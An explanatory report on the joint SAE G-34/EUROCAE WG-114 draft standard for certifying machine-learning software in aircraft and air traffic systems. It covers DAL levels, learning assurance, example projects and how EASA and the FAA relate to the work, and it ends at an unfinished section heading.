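# SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114: Standards for Certifying Machine Learning in Aviation

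## Why did aviation need a new standard for machine learning, and who is writing it?

SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 are two committees of aviation specialists that have worked as one group since 2019. SAE International is an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, is a similar body in Europe. The joint committee is writing a standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. The standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is still a draft. On 27 October 2026, the group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, listed a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

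Aviation already has detailed software standards, but they rely on two things that machine-learned software lacks: a written description of what the program should do, and code that an inspector can trace line by line back to that description.

### How a regulator approves an aircraft system today

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the European rules as a requirement that a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The rules don't specify how a manufacturer proves this. Industry bodies publish standards for that purpose, and a regulator announces which of them it accepts as a means of compliance, a way of showing that a product meets the regulation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses AMC 20-115D to accept the software standard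 and AMC 20-152A to accept the hardware standard.

Work on a new system starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list each function on board and what would happen if it were lost or malfunctioned, according to the glossary of The Air Current, a trade publication. The severity of those consequences determines the development assurance level, or DAL. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where it would not affect safety. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, a failure that calls for DAL A on a large passenger aircraft may call for only DAL C on many small ones.

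A higher level means more development assurance, the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Nobody can test complex software on every possible input, so regulators look at how developers built it as well as how it performs. Four documents cover different parts of this work.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ARP4754B / ED-79B | Development of the aircraft and its systems |
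| ARP4761A / ED-135 | Safety assessment, including the hazard assessment |
| DO-178C / ED-12C | Software |
| DO-254 / ED-80 | Electronic hardware |

The first of these, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), is the higher-level document and refers readers to the others for the subjects they cover. Ground-based air traffic systems have their own, similar rules and software standards.

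At the software level, engineers break the system's requirements into increasingly detailed ones until a programmer can turn each into code. They record the links between requirements and code, so that every requirement has code and every piece of code has a requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Untested code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for. DO-178C calls for coverage of every statement at DAL C and for progressively stricter measures at B and A.

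### Where learned software falls outside the standards

The industry had begun to examine the problem before the committee published anything. In *Final Report AFE 87*, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) described a project involving Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. They observed that current assurance requires explicitly specified behaviour, traceable down to the source code, and that machine learning lacks this explicit specification. Redman is now the committee's document editor.

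The committee's own analysis, AIR6988/ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, came out on 30 April 2021. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards cannot be reliably used. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee concluded that those standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

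The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that has to find the runway. No engineer can describe in words every way a runway may look in every weather, light and sensor condition, so developers collect perhaps millions of images and let training fill in what the written requirement leaves out. The data set then becomes part of the specification, so engineers can't use that part to check whether the data set is wrong. They still need an independent statement of the conditions the system must handle, and a way to show that the images represent those conditions.

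Machine learning also breaks traceability, the links DO-178C requires between each requirement and the code that implements it. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, which the program multiplies and adds to turn an image into an answer. An inspector can check that the arithmetic is correct, but no single weight implements "find the runway in rain", so that requirement can't be traced to a specific part of the program.

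Structural coverage survives as a number and loses its use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can bring a neural network to 100% coverage. A very small network is enough to see why. Suppose it has to compute the vertical distance between two aircraft from their heights *a* and *b*, in thousands of feet. It has two units, and the whole program is this:

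```
output = 0
for each unit i:
    s = w[i,1] * a + w[i,2] * b
    if s < 0:
        s = 0
    output = output + v[i] * s
```

The first unit has weights 1 and −1, so it computes *a* − *b*. The second has weights −1 and 1, so it computes *b* − *a*. A negative result becomes zero. If both output weights *v* equal 1, the network gives the right distance every time. Now suppose training went wrong and left the second output weight at 0.1.

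A tester tries *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The first unit gives 2, and the second gives −2, which the program resets to 0. The output is 1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2, or 2,000 feet, which is correct. This one test runs every line and takes the "if" both ways, so it achieves full coverage even by the stricter measures for DAL A and B. But if the aircraft are swapped, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the output is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, or 200 feet, when the true distance is still 2,000 feet. The network is wrong by a factor of ten whenever the second aircraft is higher. The first test could not reveal this because it multiplied the faulty weight by zero.

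A programmer solving the same problem by hand would probably have written two branches, one for each aircraft being the higher one. The same test would have missed the second branch, the coverage tool would have flagged it, and the next test would have found any mistake there. The network runs the same lines of code in both cases, and the difference in how it handles them is in the weights, which coverage does not measure. A network with millions of weights can use hardly more code than this one.

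The committee has chosen to cover models built by offline supervised learning first. Developers train such a model before deployment on examples labeled with the right answer, such as images with the runway marked, and then freeze it. On suitable hardware, a frozen model can return the same output for the same input every time, so EUROCAE's description of the working group is misleading for these models when it still refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Redman and colleagues had already concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not keep learning in service. Freezing the model gives inspectors a fixed object to examine, but its weights remain just as hard to interpret.

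The gap is also narrower for low-criticality software. At DAL D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tracing down to the code. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argued that a low-criticality learned function could satisfy the existing standards under certain assumptions about its development. If they are right, the first issue of the new standard, which goes no higher than DAL C, matters most at that level.

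Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, compared the committee's list of objectives with several existing guidelines from aviation, the car industry and general industry that might have served instead of a new standard. Only three covered more than half of the objectives. Several of the researchers had helped write the committee's draft, which they used as the benchmark, so the result shows how far the other guidelines differ from the draft but not whether the draft is better.

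### The committee and its timetable

SAE and EUROCAE announced the new groups on 19 June 2019, during the week of the Paris Airshow, and the joint committee first met at the end of August. The plan in EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) was to release the statement of concerns within six months, but it took nearly two years.

Membership grew quickly. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, a conference talk by three of the group's leaders, counted more than 500 engineers and researchers. Participants include aircraft, engine and equipment makers, airlines, and regulators such as EASA, the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. EUROCAE's two current chairs come from Airbus and Thales. Companies that will have to comply with the standard are therefore leading its development, as is normal for an industry standard. Regulators act as a check on them because they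 don't have to accept the result.

Six subgroups draft the standard. They cover applications in the air and on the ground, the machine learning lifecycle, implementation and verification, system-level safety, human factors, and information security. The information security subgroup dates from 2025, and the committee has left both human factors and security out of the first issue. According to SAE Update (2024), about 40 members attended the 24th full meeting in person in Brazil in December 2023, and more than 100 joined online, to work through draft 5B.

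A second publication, the 25-page taxonomy AIR6987/ER-027, appeared on 12 December 2024. It classifies the AI techniques that aeronautical products might use. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) explicitly excludes guidance, objectives and safety considerations, so developers can use it only for vocabulary.

The first SAE ballot on the draft standard ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was still answering them on 1 August, when EUROCAE opened the text for public comment until mid-September. The committee's September slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe Draft 7 and a second SAE ballot planned for March 2026. Neither organisation appears to have announced the standard's publication or reported publicly whether the second ballot took place.

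The title of ED-324 changed during development. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) presented a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". Slides from the same month used "Development and Assurance guidelines", and EUROCAE now lists "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". "Machine learning" describes what the first issue covers more accurately than "AI", and dropping "certification approval" makes sense because only a regulator can grant that. "Considerations" sounds weaker than "standard", but DO-178C has the same word in its title and regulators have relied on it for years.

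The planned publication date has been pushed back repeatedly. The 2021 talk listed a first issue for 2022 and a second, on other AI techniques, for 2024. A copy of EUROCAE's web page from around mid-2025 gave a target of the end of that year. The target was June 2026 in the August 2025 slides and the third quarter of 2026 in the annual report, and the web page now lists the end of 2026. Three companion reports, on use cases, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and supporting information, are due in June 2027. The committee originally planned the use cases report for 2021.

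Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that a consensus standard might take many years, as DO-178C did, and so far they have been right. Part of the reason is that each of the 1,800 comments needs an answer. The committee also spent several years resolving "conflicting views", according to SAE Update, before settling on what it called a minimum viable product for the first issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about the draft is whether it will arrive in time for the agency's own rulemaking on AI.

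The same three engineers, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also make the best case for accepting the delay. Aircraft cross borders, and regulators recognise one another's approvals largely because they accept the same jointly written standards, as American and European regulators do with DO-178C for software. Without an equivalent for machine learning, a manufacturer might have to prepare two different sets of evidence for one product, and the cost could keep the technology out of aircraft. The engineers' employers would gain from a single process, but the point about duplicated work is still valid. Some projects can continue in the meantime because both regulators can consider applications case by case. However, each applicant has to negotiate what counts as sufficient evidence without a published text that both regulators have agreed to accept.

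## What does the draft standard ask a developer to do?

The draft standard leaves the existing documents in place and adds a stage between them. Engineers still start from the aircraft and its systems under ARP4754B and finish by producing software under DO-178C or electronics under DO-254. In a conventional project, system engineers pass their requirements straight to the people who write the software or design the circuits. With a learned function, the developer must first specify a model, collect data, and train and check the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this added stage to the one that DO-297 provides for integrated modular avionics, the shared computers that run several aircraft functions at once.

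### A life cycle shaped like a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from general requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs back up through tests that check each level of the design. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, turned the V into a W in a March 2020 report on neural networks, after a ten-month joint project. The W has an extra V because developers in effect build the model twice, once on the computers where they train it and again on the hardware that will run it in service, and good results on the first don't automatically carry over to the second. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes each step of the W in its account of the follow-up project.

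The committee's draft has the same shape. As Bezzecchi and colleagues described it in 2025, the work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | What the developer produces | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| System design and safety assessment | System requirements, DAL, operating conditions | ARP4754B, ARP4761A |
| Learning | Model requirements, data sets, trained model | Draft standard |
| Implementation | Code or electronics that run the model | DO-178C, DO-254 |
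| Check of the implemented model | Evidence that it still performs as trained | Draft standard |
| System integration | Evidence that the whole system meets its requirements | ARP4754B |

The draft standard's aim is learning assurance, EASA's term for development assurance that also covers data, training and the trained model's performance. An error in hand-written software is usually a wrong line of code or a wrong requirement, but an error in a learned function may also be a mislabeled image, a type of weather missing from the data, or a test image included in the training set by mistake. Developers therefore have to check the data for errors as well as the code and requirements.

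### The machine learning constituent

All this work applies to a unit called the machine learning constituent, or MLC. In their August 2025 slides on Draft 7, SAE International and EUROCAE define it as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A model that processes camera images, for instance, needs code to resize each image first and code to convert the model's output into a position. An error in either piece of code can make the position wrong even if the model works correctly.

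An MLC falls into one of two categories. A category 1 MLC contains items, which are pieces of hardware or software that each meet a defined set of requirements. For example, the resizing code might run on an ordinary processor and the model on a separate chip. Each item then goes through DO-178C or DO-254. A category 2 MLC is only part of an item, such as a model inside a larger program, and goes through the software or hardware process along with the conventional code around it.

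The Air Current's glossary describes the MLC as a change to conventional practice because it sits at a new level between system and item. The committee's slides emphasize that the draft leaves the existing system-level standards unchanged. Both descriptions are fair, since ARP4754B does not need to change, but system engineers will have to divide their work in a way it does not describe.

### From operating conditions to a data set

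*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) applies an interim version of the draft to an industrial product, a ground system that detects drones entering a sensitive area. A radar picks up objects within 5 km, and a camera confirms what they are. The machine-learning component has to find drones in the camera image at distances of up to 800 m and draw a box around each one. The paper shows what many of the steps in the draft involve, but despite its title, it covers only part of the process and reports no approval by a regulator.

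For an aircraft system, developers begin with the usual functional hazard assessment. If the result is higher than DAL C, they cannot use the draft. At DAL C or lower, the severity of a failure determines which objectives they must meet and what evidence they must produce, so a DAL C function needs more work than a DAL D one. The committee warns in its slides that the number of objectives may still change.

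The developer next defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the function is meant to work. The drone team started from scenarios written by experts. In one, a drone 50 cm wide approaches from the left at 1 m/s on a clear winter afternoon, with low buildings behind it and the sun in the picture. The team derived limits from many such scenarios: drones with two or four rotors and between 0.5 and 1 m in size, urban to rural surroundings, 6 am to 10 pm, and sunny to slightly cloudy skies.

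These limits describe real-world conditions, but the model receives only pixels, so developers have to restate them as properties of images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a camera that finds the runway during landing. It describes the aircraft's position and attitude with six numbers, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and uses geometry to work out where the runway could appear in the image. It expresses weather as ranges of brightness and contrast. According to the paper, the draft then requires developers to set data quality requirements, which cover matters such as completeness, accuracy and how closely the data match real operating conditions.

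Developers may also have to go back and revise earlier decisions. Cappi and colleagues found the task too hard as first stated, so they limited it to airports with standard threshold stripes and to pictures that show the whole runway and only one runway the aircraft could be approaching. Such restrictions change where the aircraft may use the function, so system engineers have to accept them.

Developers must also deal with unusual cases. The drone team wanted the training and test data to include edge cases, such as a drone painted green against grass. They also proposed forbidding installation near airports to make one kind of outlier rare, a distant airplane that looks like a small drone. This rule makes the model's task easier, but only if customers obey it.

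The MLC also needs measurable requirements, and because a learned function will sometimes be wrong, developers have to specify how often errors are acceptable. The drone team required at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest, with fewer than 20% false alarms and an answer within 50 milliseconds. They also required a "non missed UAV rate of less than 20%", which taken literally means that the system must miss more than four drones out of five, surely the opposite of what they meant. The draft includes a separate step, ML validation, in which developers check that the requirements are correct and complete, and it should catch errors like this.

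The team then checked its existing images against the ODD and found a serious bias. The ODD allowed drones to appear anywhere in the picture, but 70% of them were in a narrow area at the center. A model trained on those images might learn to detect drones only there. To correct this, the team surrounded each picture with background images and cut out a random window of 640 by 640 pixels that still contained the drone. They also varied the brightness and combined pictures into mosaics. These changes more than tripled the data set and spread the drones evenly, but added no new types of drone.

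### Training the model and checking it

Developers divide the data into three sets. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines them by their use: training data to build the model, validation data to tune it, and test data to evaluate the finished model. The word "validation" is confusing here because in aviation standards it means checking that the requirements are right.

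Keeping the test set separate matters most. If developers try twenty models on it and keep the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. Cima and colleagues therefore use the test set only after training has produced a single chosen model, and warn that anyone testing several models must control the process carefully.

The drone team split its data after creating the altered images. Two windows cut from the same photograph could therefore end up in different sets. If that happened, the test would contain near-copies of training pictures and the score would be too high. The paper mentions no rule to prevent this. Splitting the original photographs before altering them is safer.

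The team compared two well-known object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Their accuracy was similar, but Faster R-CNN was too slow, so the team chose a small version of YOLOv3. Shrinking the camera image to fit the model would have made distant drones even harder to detect, so for the farthest zone the team cut each image into eight overlapping tiles and ran the model on each tile.

The next step is to verify the trained model against its requirements. The example does not show this step. Belcaid and colleagues report no measured detection accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the system reached 80% or 90%.

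In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) worked from the 2025 consultation draft and assumed DAL C. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so the team trained a network to estimate it at takeoff from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, recorded over about 12 seconds. They required an average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight and measured 1.9% on 2,110 test samples.

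They also require that a tiny rounding change in the inputs barely affects the answer (stability) and that no valid input pushes a calculation outside its permitted range (robustness). The drone study listed requirements for accuracy, output format and speed, but none for stability or robustness.

### Moving the model to its final hardware

Developers move on to DO-178C and DO-254 once they have a complete description of the trained model, including its structure and weights. DO-178C begins with high-level software requirements. The helicopter team found it unclear how these should relate to the MLC requirements, so they treated the two as the same. They also stored the weights in a data file separate from the program, which DO-178C allows. This lets them retrain the model without redoing the documentation for the code, as long as the new weights stay within set limits.

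Speed was the main problem for the drone team. An ordinary processor was too slow, so they moved the model to a graphics processor. Each tile took 26 milliseconds at first, 20 after they replaced some layers with ones that need less computation, and 15 after they switched to less precise numbers. The paper concludes that this meets the 50-millisecond limit. But a picture of the farthest zone has eight tiles, which would take 120 milliseconds to process one at a time, and the team found that batching them saved no time. The model therefore seems to meet the limit for a single tile but not for a whole picture.

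Faster hardware also makes it harder to trace how the model becomes a running program. The graphics processor relied on a closed-source library from its manufacturer, Nvidia, so the drone team wrote their own code for the main calculation. The replacement was slower but, they said, still fast enough. Even then, they could trace the program only as far as Nvidia's drivers. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, had a similar problem with TVM, a compiler that translates neural networks for specialized chips. TVM transforms the network so many times that engineers struggle to follow the result. The researchers wrote a simpler compiler that saves its output at every step, and tried it on a small network in a simulator.

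Developers then have to show that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one. The draft asks them to state in advance how much difference they will accept. The helicopter team required every output to match to the last bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight passed. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently. A stricter compiler setting fixed the mismatch. Because the outputs matched, the team could reuse the accuracy results from the trained model, although it had compared the two models' outputs only on the test samples.

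Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that if an MLC spans several items, developers can confirm that it faithfully copies the trained model only after putting the items together. The MLC then goes back to the system engineers, who test the whole system in the usual way.

### What formal methods can add

Formal methods use mathematical proof to cover every input in a range, whereas a test covers one input at a time. The draft allows them, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video in which two committee members discuss the use of formal methods. The helicopter team used a simple formal method, interval bound propagation, to show that no calculation inside the network could overflow.

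For example, suppose both heights in the previous section's height-difference network lie between 0 and 40, in thousands of feet. The first unit computes *a* − *b*, which lies between −40 and 40, and resets negative results to zero, so its output lies between 0 and 40. The second unit has the same range. If both output weights are 1, the network's output must lie between 0 and 80 for every possible pair of heights, so a number format that can hold 80 will never overflow here. The bound is loose because the two units are never positive together, so the true maximum is 40.

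With the faulty weight of 0.1, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 44. The network is wrong by a factor of ten whenever the second aircraft is higher, but it still passes the overflow check because a proof covers only the property that engineers chose to prove.

Proving stronger properties is difficult. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to do so for networks used in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of several tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

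Christensen and colleagues avoided this problem by checking a network's answer at every point on a grid of possible encounters, in simplified versions of the system. In their best designs, the network was right at least 97% of the time, and a lookup table supplied the correct answer for the rest. The combination is always right at the grid points, but the check does not cover the points between them. It is a good solution for collision avoidance, where engineers already have a full table of correct answers and want to compress it, but no such table exists for pictures of drones.

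### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue covers only frozen, supervised models, and only up to a certain assurance level. According to the August 2025 slides, it applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, up to DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. AL 3 and SWAL 2 are the limits for ground software. AL is the assurance level in DO-278A/ED-109A, which runs from 1, the strictest, to 6, and AL 3 corresponds to DAL C. SWAL is the software assurance level in ED-153, which runs from 1, the strictest, to 4.

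The committee set these limits mainly out of caution. Its slides describe the DAL ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the restriction to offline supervised learning as a way to keep models from changing in service. Disagreement also played a part, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the members, who include regulators, had not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

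These limits can exclude parts that would make a system safer. The helicopter team wanted a second model to warn when flight data look unlike anything in the training set. The team had to leave that model out of the MLC because it uses unsupervised learning, which works without labeled answers and is outside the draft's scope.

Information security and human factors are also missing from the first issue. A developer could meet every objective in it without asking whether someone had tampered with the training images, or whether a pilot would notice a wrong answer. Security is probably missing because the committee approved the security subgroup only in July 2025, and the subgroup was still writing its charter a month later.

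The committee has also redefined the MLC since the drone study. The interim draft defined it as a set of hardware or software items that implement machine learning. Draft 7 defines it by its models and their data processing, which allows for category 2, where the MLC is smaller than an item. Under Draft 7, the drone team would probably have chosen the same data and model, but it would also have had to decide which category its detector belongs to.

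Besides the three companion reports due in June 2027, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists one on human factors and one on information security, both with the same target date as the standard. These two will assess concerns, and the companion report on reinforcement learning is partly a gap analysis, so none of the three is likely to contain finished requirements. None of the five titles includes DAL A or B.

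## How do European and US regulators use the committee's work?

Neither EASA nor the FAA has committed to accepting the draft standard as a means of compliance, though both endorse the committee's statement of concerns. Both have applicants who want to use machine learning before the standard is finished. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach to this problem "standards first" and the FAA's "applications first". EASA wrote general guidance and is now turning it into rules, while the FAA works through individual projects and plans to generalise from them later.

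### EASA's guidance

EASA set up an AI task force in October 2018, before the joint committee existed, and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. In a series of concept papers that followed, EASA tells applicants what evidence it expects while no industry standard exists. The first paper, in December 2021, covered systems that assist people, and the second, in March 2024, added systems that share tasks with people. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan to include symbolic AI, programs that reason from explicit rules and stored knowledge. EASA said some applicants were returning to this older technique because of aviation's safety requirements.

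EASA sorts applications into three main levels by how much they leave to a person. At Level 1, the system helps someone gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automated information processing with no link to a decision.

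These levels are separate from the DALs, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A program that suggests a cruising altitude and one that points out the runway in fog would both be Level 1, but an error in the second could be far more dangerous.

By May 2023, before a standard was available, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules don't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA does not appear to have announced one. The label "standards first" is slightly misleading, because EASA's own guidance came first and the agency has been handling individual applications alongside it, much as the FAA does.

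### From the AI Act to aviation rules

EASA is preparing rules, under a project called RMT.0742, to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI to aviation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements cover matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 brings them into aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation.

The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA first proposes a general framework, then writes means of compliance and guidance for it. It next adapts the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and finally those for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from aircraft design to air traffic controller licensing.

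EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as its main subjects. Applicants would have to show that a system works safely within its stated operating conditions and that its data are suitable. They would also have to explain its outputs to users and give people a workable role in overseeing it. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it includes unsupervised as well as supervised learning, so it is wider than the draft standard. It would cover the helicopter team's unsupervised warning model, for example.

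The link between this proposal and the committee's work is indirect. The terms of reference name the second concept paper as the basis for the rules. Neither they nor EASA's public summary of the proposal mentions the draft standard. In November 2025 EASA had no finished standard to cite. A finished standard would fit most naturally among the means of compliance, alongside DO-178C.

EASA originally allowed three months for comments, but the comment period did not close until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual domains. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows this whole phase of work running until 2027.

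### How EASA's objectives match the draft

An applicant who followed the draft would already have done much of what EASA asks. The two texts share the W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance, and the committee took the MLC from EASA. They also start with the same limits on training method and DAL. EASA numbers its objectives, with DM for data management and LM for learning management. Going by Bezzecchi and colleagues' description of both documents, they correspond roughly as follows:

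| EASA objective | What the developer has to do | Nearest step in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set data quality requirements and check the data against them | Data management and verification |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Requirements and verification |
| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them | Model design |
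| LM-04 | Give a measurable bound on generalisation | None described |
| LM-06 | Show that moving the model to its final platform does not degrade it | Check of the implemented model |

The committee has examined how its draft standard corresponds to EASA's concept paper. In April 2025, EUROCAE announced a video on traceability between the two documents, with an EASA specialist among the speakers.

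LM-04 is the most difficult objective in the table. Developers can measure errors on a test set, but EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. EASA funded the MLEAP research project partly to find practical ways to provide that limit.

The first issue of the standard leaves out other parts of EASA's framework, most clearly human factors and ethics. EASA also wants explanations that pilots can use during a flight, and recorded data that investigators can use after an accident. Even if EASA accepts the standard in full, an applicant will need separate evidence for all of these.

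EASA has set conditions for recognising the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it must continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, and must address every step from requirements to the implemented model. EASA also wants it to reflect practice across a wide range of companies and to be supported by several use cases. The last condition may be the hardest to meet on time, because the committee's report on use cases is due six months after the standard.

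The gap in scope will probably grow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue of its standard. EASA could therefore have guidance in use before the industry has a standard, as it did with supervised learning.

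### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA started a few years later. After a series of meetings with industry, it published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The agency expects its existing regulations to work for frozen models, because those regulations already require any system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. But it considers the detailed software and hardware guidance inadequate, mainly because of the traceability problem that the committee also identified.

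The roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system stays fixed in service. Its developer may collect flight data and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can check each version in advance. The FAA thinks such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification, and gives them low priority.

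The FAA's distinction differs slightly from the committee's. The FAA would count a model as learned if it was trained by trial and reward in a simulator and then frozen, but the first issue of the committee's draft excludes such a model because its training was not supervised.

The agencies also use different language. EASA writes about trustworthy AI and human-AI teaming. The FAA tells its readers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer and avoids mentioning trust in AI, because describing a system as human-like can obscure who is responsible for it. The FAA also leaves out ethics except where it affects safety, as with a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The draft leaves these subjects out, which should make it easier for both agencies to accept.

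Under the roadmap, the FAA was to base its policy on experience. It planned drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for late 2024, then position papers on specific uses of machine learning in early 2026. It set no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which it normally accepts a standard. The agency does not appear to have published any of these. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts.

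The FAA has gone further in research than in policy. It sponsored a July 2026 report by GE engineers, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, about a system at a level of criticality for which the committee has no agreed guidance. The report uses the Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA has been exploring with NASA. Under this framework, an applicant argues that the system's intent is right, that the system is built correctly, and that it does nothing harmful beyond that intent. This argument replaces a list of development steps to follow.

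### Process or finished product?

The FAA supports the committee's work and names the standard in its roadmap, but it has an objection to the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the text puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on testing what they finally install. It wants applicants to set requirements for, and then measure, six characteristics of the model:

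- precision, or how closely its output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

For example, developers could document every stage of the height-difference network's training and still end up with the faulty weight. Measuring the finished network's error would expose the fault only if the test data included cases where the second aircraft was higher. The draft's data management process is meant to catch this kind of gap in the data.

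Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other, and the draft does include tests of the trained and implemented model. The disagreement is therefore about emphasis and looks solvable. The committee seems to have tried to reassure the FAA when it presented Draft 7 at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The slides, from SAE International and EUROCAE, describe the draft as taking "a performance-based approach". The FAA has also suggested a separate industry standard for validating some learned models as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs.

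### The Recommended Cruise Level case

Until it has a general policy, the FAA uses issue papers, which record how one applicant will show compliance on a point that existing guidance does not settle. The best-documented example for machine learning is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude to a pilot. Its compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

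Collins chose the function because it was modest. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only DAL D. Collins engineer Kyle Ford explains in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Ford's team worked with the FAA for more than a year.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's structure, intended use and ODD, the training data and how the company had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings. It also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard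 orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Being only a small part of a larger program did not reduce the assurance required of the network, and EASA takes the same position.

This is progress, but the FAA approved only a method of showing compliance. Neither account reports that the agency has approved equipment containing the network, and neither gives an error rate. Both accounts also come from the applicant's side, since one of Bezzecchi's two co-authors works for Collins. The case was also favourable because the network replaces a conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably use to calculate the right answer for any test, as they can with the ACAS Xu tables.

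### Do the existing standards already suffice at DAL D?

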